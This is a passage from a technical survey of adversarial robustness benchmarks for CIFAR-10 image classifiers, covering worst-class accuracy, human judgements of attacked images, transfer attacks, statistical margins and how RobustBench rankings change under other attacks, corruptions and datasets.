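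TRADES with β = 1 and FRL with weights have almost the same average robust accuracy, 42.3% and 42.4%. But in the worst class, TRADES classifies 153 of 1,000 images correctly under attack, while FRL classifies 267 correctly, a gain of 11.4 points. Average robust accuracy across the other nine classes is 1.2 points lower with FRL, at 44.1% compared with 45.3% for TRADES. An attacker who can choose which class to target would therefore find FRL harder to fool.

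Combining both parts of FRL gives the best worst-class result. Compared with plain adversarial training, it raises both average and worst-class robust accuracy but lowers average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. TRADES with β = 6 is a tougher comparison, because FRL also uses the TRADES penalty. FRL's robust accuracy is 8.1 points higher than that of TRADES in the worst class, but 3.4 points lower on average.

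When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the boundary error of deer, fewer deer images crossed the decision boundary under attack, but the model misclassified more of them without an attack. Larger training perturbations reduced the boundary error without this side effect.

Benz and colleagues used a simpler rule and lost much more average accuracy. After each epoch they raised the weight of every class below the average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the weight of every class above it by the same amount. On a ResNet-56, robust accuracy for cats rose by around seven points, but the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. In an undefended network, giving cats a fixed weight of 100 raised their clean accuracy from 83.7% to 97.0% but lowered overall clean accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%. A good remedy should therefore improve whichever class is worst after training.

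Later methods try other ways to balance the classes. Shah and colleagues list CFA (2023), which adapts the strength of the training attack to each class, and a 2025 method that adds a penalty based on the network's confusion matrix under attack. Soft-label distillation, the 2025 approach mentioned above, trains a small network on graded labels meant to counter bias between classes.

FRL's results come from PGD, so they need to be confirmed with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack, especially since Temperature-PGD lowered accuracy most in the weakest classes. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* reports that its worst-class gain remains under AutoAttack, and *WAT* (2023) reports that its ResNet-18 protects the most vulnerable class better than TRADES under both PGD-100 and AutoAttack.

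### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their leading network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and noted whether their confidence was low. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

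The three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images, roughly 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. If people also recognise all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set is 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with higher confidence. This divides the test set as follows:

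| Result for the leading network | Images |
|---|---|
| Correct under AutoAttack | 7,371 |
| Wrong, but the attacked image is valid | 1,902 |
| Wrong, and the attacked image is invalid | 727 |

About 39% of the 727 invalid images are deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest are ambiguous and show no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and average human accuracy to 96.46%.

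By this count, a classifier that recognised every valid image would score about 92.7% on the full test set. To score higher, it would have to guess the original labels of images that no longer show them. The leading network is 19 points below this ceiling, so invalid images explain only 28% of its errors.

The ceiling is a rough estimate. All three people who judged the images belonged to the team that trained the network, and nobody checked whether the other 7,371 attacked images were still recognisable. Removing invalid images from the network's failures alone can only raise its score. The list also applies to only one network, because AutoAttack produces different images for each model. A fair comparison on valid images would need new human judgements for every network.

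The network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, so some of the human errors may have nothing to do with AutoAttack. Even on the unaltered versions, people disagreed with the official label about one time in nine. These disagreements may come from wrong labels in CIFAR-10, blurred photographs or careless answers. A wrong label lowers both the clean and robust accuracy of a network that recognises the object correctly. But one in nine of the 2,629 images is only about 3% of the test set, so label errors can explain little of the 26% that the network gets wrong.

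Invalid images can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like a dog after ten steps of PGD, the kind of attack they use in adversarial training. The network then learns to label this image a horse. Filtering out such images during training might help, but they did not test this.

### Images that several defences lose

The class figures show that two different defences must fail on many of the same images. Under PGD, Tian and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassifies 74.7% of cats and their TRADES network misclassifies 70.6%. Those shares add up to 145.3%, so at least 45.3% of cats must be misclassified by both. The minimum overlap is 23.1% for birds, 22.7% for deer and 17.5% for dogs. Across the four classes, it amounts to about 11% of the test set. The averages alone would not reveal any overlap, because the two networks misclassify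 47.9% and 43.7% of all images, which add up to less than 100%.

This minimum concerns the original photographs, which the attacker alters differently for each network, but a single altered image can also fool several defended networks. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) made adversarial images with nine attacks at 8/255 and tested them on 66 other defended CIFAR-10 models, using the whole test set. Images made on even the least effective defended model lowered the targets' accuracy by 4.6 points more, on average, than images made on undefended models. Against undefended targets, images made on undefended models were 49 points more effective than those made on the best defended model.

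Defended networks share weaknesses that undefended networks do not have to the same degree. An attacker who knows only that a target is defended can exploit them by building the attack on any public robust model. Fenaux and colleagues found that it mattered little how robust that model was.

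## Do rankings at 8/255 hold under other conditions?

A network with a large lead at 8/255 usually stays ahead under the ℓ2 limit or on new photographs of the same kind. Such a lead is a much weaker guide to accuracy in fog, under attacks that change colours or shapes, or on larger photographs. Even at 8/255, a lead of less than half a percentage point is often too small to rank two networks.

### One point on a curve

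Robust accuracy at a given limit is the share of images for which the smallest change that causes a misclassification is larger than that limit. Plotted against the limit, it starts at clean accuracy and never rises. The area under the curve equals the average size of that smallest change, with images misclassified from the start counting as zero.

A single point on the curve leaves out how far the images are from the limit. In this made-up example, two networks classify the same five images:

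| Network | Smallest successful changes, in levels | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 9, 9, 9 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 6.0 |
| B | 6, 7, 7, 12, 14 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 9.2 |

Network A leads only for limits from 7/255 to just under 9/255. Training against changes of up to 8/255 rewards distances just above 8/255, so real networks could plausibly show a milder form of this pattern.

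RobustBench reports each model's accuracy at two perturbation limits, 0 (clean accuracy) and 8/255 (robust accuracy). The vision transformer XCiT-L12 has 91.73% and 57.58%, while Rebuffi's WRN-28-10 with generated images has 87.33% and 60.73%. The transformer leads by 4.4 points at 0 and trails by 3.2 at 8/255, so their accuracy curves must cross between these limits. If both curves were straight lines, they would cross at about 4.7/255, and the transformer would be more accurate at any smaller limit.

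The certified-accuracy curves for Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 classifiers also cross, between ℓ2 radii of 0.25 and 0.5.

### ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits

Croce and colleagues maintain a list of downloadable networks, with separate tables for the 8/255 limit and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. In the copy of 22 May 2026, 14 entries in the ℓ2 table have a counterpart at 8/255 from the same paper with the same architecture. Developers trained each network for its own limit, so the tables compare training methods rather than one network under both attacks.

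These 14 entries form 91 pairs, and 88 pairs have the same order under both limits. The other three pairs come from these five entries:

| Network | Added training images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal (2020), WRN-70-16 | none | 57.14 | 74.50 |
| Rade, ResNet-18 | generated | 57.09 | 76.15 |
| Rebuffi, ResNet-18 | generated | 56.66 | 75.86 |
| AWP, WRN-34-10 | none | 56.17 | 73.66 |
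| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | generated | 55.54 | 74.41 |

Gowal's network falls behind Rade's and Rebuffi's, and the AWP network falls behind Sehwag's. In each case, a small network trained on generated images overtakes a larger one trained without them. But the larger networks led by only 0.05 to 0.63 points at 8/255.

The ℓ2 table no longer supports MeanSparse's reported gain under this limit. It now lists MeanSparse at 84.33%, below the unmodified network's 84.97%, presumably after a BPDA attack like those at 8/255.

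RobustBench has no ℓ1 table, although Croce and colleagues name ℓ1 limits and combinations of limits as possible additions. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of all changes, so a limit of 12 would let an attacker switch 12 pixel values from 0 to full brightness. Adversarial training at 8/255 never produces such images.

Some developers train models against several perturbation limits at once and count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. If 60% of images survive the ℓ∞ attack and 60% survive the ℓ2 attack, between 20% and 60% may survive both, so the combined figure cannot be calculated from the separate ones.

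### Attacks that the developers did not train for

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defences against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Besides ordinary ℓp attacks, they included attacks that shift colours, move or stretch parts of the image, or alter its JPEG compression. Accuracies under such different attacks are hard to compare directly, so they divide each one by the best accuracy that any model achieves under the same attack:

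competitiveness ratio = 100 · acc(h, P) / acc*(P).

Here h is the defended model and P the attack. They estimate the best accuracy, acc*, by adversarial training against P itself. A made-up example with two attacks shows how the ranking can change:

| Defence | Accuracy, ℓ∞ attack (best: 60%) | Accuracy, colour attack (best: 50%) | Average ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | 5% | 55 | 10 |
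| D | 45% | 35% | 72.5 | 70 |

Defence C would rank first on an ℓ∞ leaderboard, but D does better on both combined scores, the average and the worst ratio. A defender who knows how often each attack will occur can use the average, but the worst ratio is more suitable if the attacker can choose the attack.

Dai and colleagues found that defences were reasonably robust on average, but every defence did worse than random guessing (below 10% accuracy with ten classes) under its worst attack. This result depends partly on the benchmark's strongest settings, since any classifier fails if the changes to the image are large enough. They also found that general trends from tests with one known attack do not necessarily hold across several attacks.

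A second measure, the stability constant, is the largest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength between an attack used in training and a slightly different one. Network A in the earlier example would have a high stability constant because it loses all its robust accuracy between 8/255 and 10/255.

### Fog and other corruptions

Common corruptions are disturbances, such as noise, blur and fog, that occur without an attacker. RobustBench averages accuracy over types and severities of corruption, so its figure is not a worst case. The table combines the May 2026 list with older results from Croce and colleagues for Gowal's two networks. The two Addepalli networks come from separate papers, one on training with larger limits and one on data augmentation, which varies the training images.

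| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Corrupted images | Loss from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16, real photographs | 92.23 | 66.56 | 82.82 | 9.4 |
| Gowal (2020), WRN-70-16, real photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 | 81.84 | 9.3 |
| Addepalli, larger limits, WRN-34-10 | 85.32 | 58.04 | 76.78 | 8.5 |
| Addepalli, augmentation, WRN-34-10 | 88.71 | 57.81 | 80.12 | 8.6 |
| Gowal (2020), WRN-70-16, no added images | 85.29 | 57.14 | 76.37 | 8.9 |
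| Undefended WRN-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 | 73.46 | 21.3 |

Adversarial training more than halves the accuracy lost to corruption. The five defended networks lose almost the same amount whatever their robust accuracy, so their order on corrupted images depends largely on clean accuracy. Addepalli's two networks are practically tied at 8/255 but 3.3 points apart on corrupted images, about the same as their gap in clean accuracy. Training for the ℓ2 limit helps more. Rebuffi's ℓ2 version of the first network scores 88.23% on corrupted images.

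Individual corruptions can reverse a clear ranking. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 test images with the heaviest fog:

| Network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon, WRN-28-10 | 59.53 | 31.1 |
| Rice, WRN-34-20 | 53.42 | 22.0 |
| Engstrom, ResNet-50 | 49.25 | 38.8 |
| Undefended WRN-28-10 | 0.00 | 74.4 |

Engstrom's network is ten points less robust than Carmon's at 8/255 but 7.7 points more accurate in fog. Chance does not explain this change in ranking, because the margin of error on the fog difference is about four points. The undefended network is far more accurate in fog than all three defended networks.

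### How large must a lead be?

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. For an accuracy p on n images, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ).

At 73.7% on 10,000 images this is ±0.9 points. At 70% accuracy, the margin for different numbers of images is:

| Test images | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 512 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, in points | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

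In RobustBench's tutorial, Carmon's network has 52% robust accuracy on 50 images against two of AutoAttack's four attacks. On the full test set, it has 59.53% against all four. The weaker attack gives the lower figure because those 50 images are harder than average. With so few images, the margin of error is about 14 points.

The attack's random choices matter much less. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a WRN-28-10 with four random seeds, and robust accuracy averaged 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points.

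Two networks tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest, because a hard photograph tends to lower both scores. Only images on which the networks disagree affect the difference. If network A alone is right on a share b of the images and network B alone on a share c, the difference is b − c, and its standard error is

√( (b + c − (b − c)²)/n ).

Peng's network leads Wang's by 0.38 points, 71.07% to 70.69%. Whether that lead exceeds the margin of error depends on how often one network fails on an image and the other doesn't. If their failures were unrelated, this would happen on about 41% of images, and the margin of error would be 1.3 points. If it happened on only 6%, the margin would still be 0.5 points. The lead exceeds the margin only if the share is below about 3.8%. The leaderboard shows only totals, so evaluators would have to attack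 both networks again and record the result for every image to find the share.

A difference between two networks may not reflect a difference between their training methods, even if it is measured perfectly, because repeated runs of the same method vary. Wang's group found a spread of about 0.12 points between runs, and Gowal's group about 0.25. If these are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a 95% margin of 0.3 to 0.7 points. That is as large as Peng's lead over Wang, but much smaller than the 2.6 points by which the leading WRN-94-16 beats Peng's network. The spread can be far larger when training is unstable, as with the two TRADES networks on CIFAR-100 that differed by ten points under AutoAttack.

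### Differences in protocol

Evaluations that report "robust accuracy at 8/255" may still differ in ways that change the result. The table gives examples. The first row is an estimate, the fourth comes from Croce and colleagues, and the rest come from earlier evaluations.

| Difference | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255 | about 0.4 points higher for TRADES |
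| Last checkpoint instead of the best | 8.2 points lower in Rice and colleagues' training run |
| 20 PGD steps instead of 100 | 1.6 points higher on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 |
| Targeted APGD with 3 classes and 20 steps instead of full AutoAttack | less than 0.5 points' difference on average |
| 5 EOT samples instead of 20 | about 19 points higher for the randomised defence DRIFT |

The first row assumes that accuracy falls evenly from the clean figure as the perturbation limit rises. TRADES loses 31.8 points over 8 levels, or about 4 per level, so a limit of 0.031, which is 0.095 levels below 8/255, would raise its accuracy by about 0.4 points. Seven of the 99 entries in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench use 0.031. Four of them are among the six networks in places 63 to 68, which are only 0.7 points apart, so testing all six at the same limit could change their order.

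AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one graphics card for the WRN-28-10 mentioned above, so evaluators take shortcuts. Using a quarter of the test set and 40 attack steps instead of 100 would cut the work to about a tenth. The smaller sample doubles the margin of error either way, while the shorter attack can only raise the measured accuracy. A fair comparison therefore requires running the same shortened test on the undefended or unmodified network too.

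### Black-box and transfer attacks

A network's accuracy under black-box attacks can't be lower than its true robust accuracy, but two networks can still rank differently. Mądry's network leads adversarial interpolation by 44.04% to 36.45% under AutoAttack, but trails it by 53.10% to 66.88% under Square Attack alone. The Square Attack ranking is relevant only if the attacker has no better method than 5,000 random queries.

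*Beware the Black-Box* tested nine defences against black-box attackers. Seven of them improved on undefended networks by less than 25%. A defence that fails under white-box attack may therefore offer little protection against weaker attackers either.

Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat. Companies usually keep their networks' weights secret and can limit queries, but an attacker who prepares an image on another network needs to submit it only once. Using a collection of 71 defended CIFAR-10 networks, they found that building transfer attacks only on undefended networks, as earlier benchmarks did, understated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

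Croce and colleagues had found a similar pattern with ten-step PGD. Adversarial images generated on one robust network transferred well to other robust networks but poorly to undefended ones. A white-box ranking does not measure this transfer.

### Other photographs and higher resolution

Rankings hold up well on other images of the same size and classes. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1, corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and CINIC-10, whose images come from a different source. Robust accuracy on these sets correlated strongly with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

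The order is less stable on CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes. The limit is again 8/255, and developers trained a separate network for each data set:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, WRN-70-16 | 70.69 | 42.66 |
| MixedNUTS | 69.71 | 41.80 |
| Decoupled KL, WRN-28-10 | 67.73 | 39.18 |
| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16, generated images | 64.20 | 34.64 |
| Rebuffi, WRN-28-10, generated images | 60.73 | 32.06 |
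| XCiT-L12 | 57.58 | 35.08 |

The top methods keep their ranks when the dataset changes from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but some lower ones do not. XCiT-L12 is 3.2 points behind Rebuffi's WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points ahead on CIFAR-100, and both gaps are larger than sampling error.

ImageNet results allow a comparison at higher resolution, though they use a perturbation limit of 4/255 and a fixed sample of 5,000 images. Few methods have entries for both data sets, and those that do often use different networks. Peng's method leads XCiT-L12 by 13.5 points on CIFAR-10 but by 1.3 on ImageNet (48.94% to 47.60%), which is within the margin of error. A data-filtering method by Chen and colleagues is half a point ahead of XCiT-L12 on CIFAR-10 but seven points behind it on ImageNet.

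The leading architectures also differ. WideResNets dominate the CIFAR-10 table, but vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks, a newer convolutional design, hold the first 16 places for ImageNet in the May 2026 list. The top two are Swin-L transformers, with robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%. The second is from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). The list has no ImageNet version of the WRN-94-16 that leads on CIFAR-10, so the results do not show that it would lose to them. Even so, a developer working with larger photographs should not choose an architecture from the CIFAR-10 table alone.
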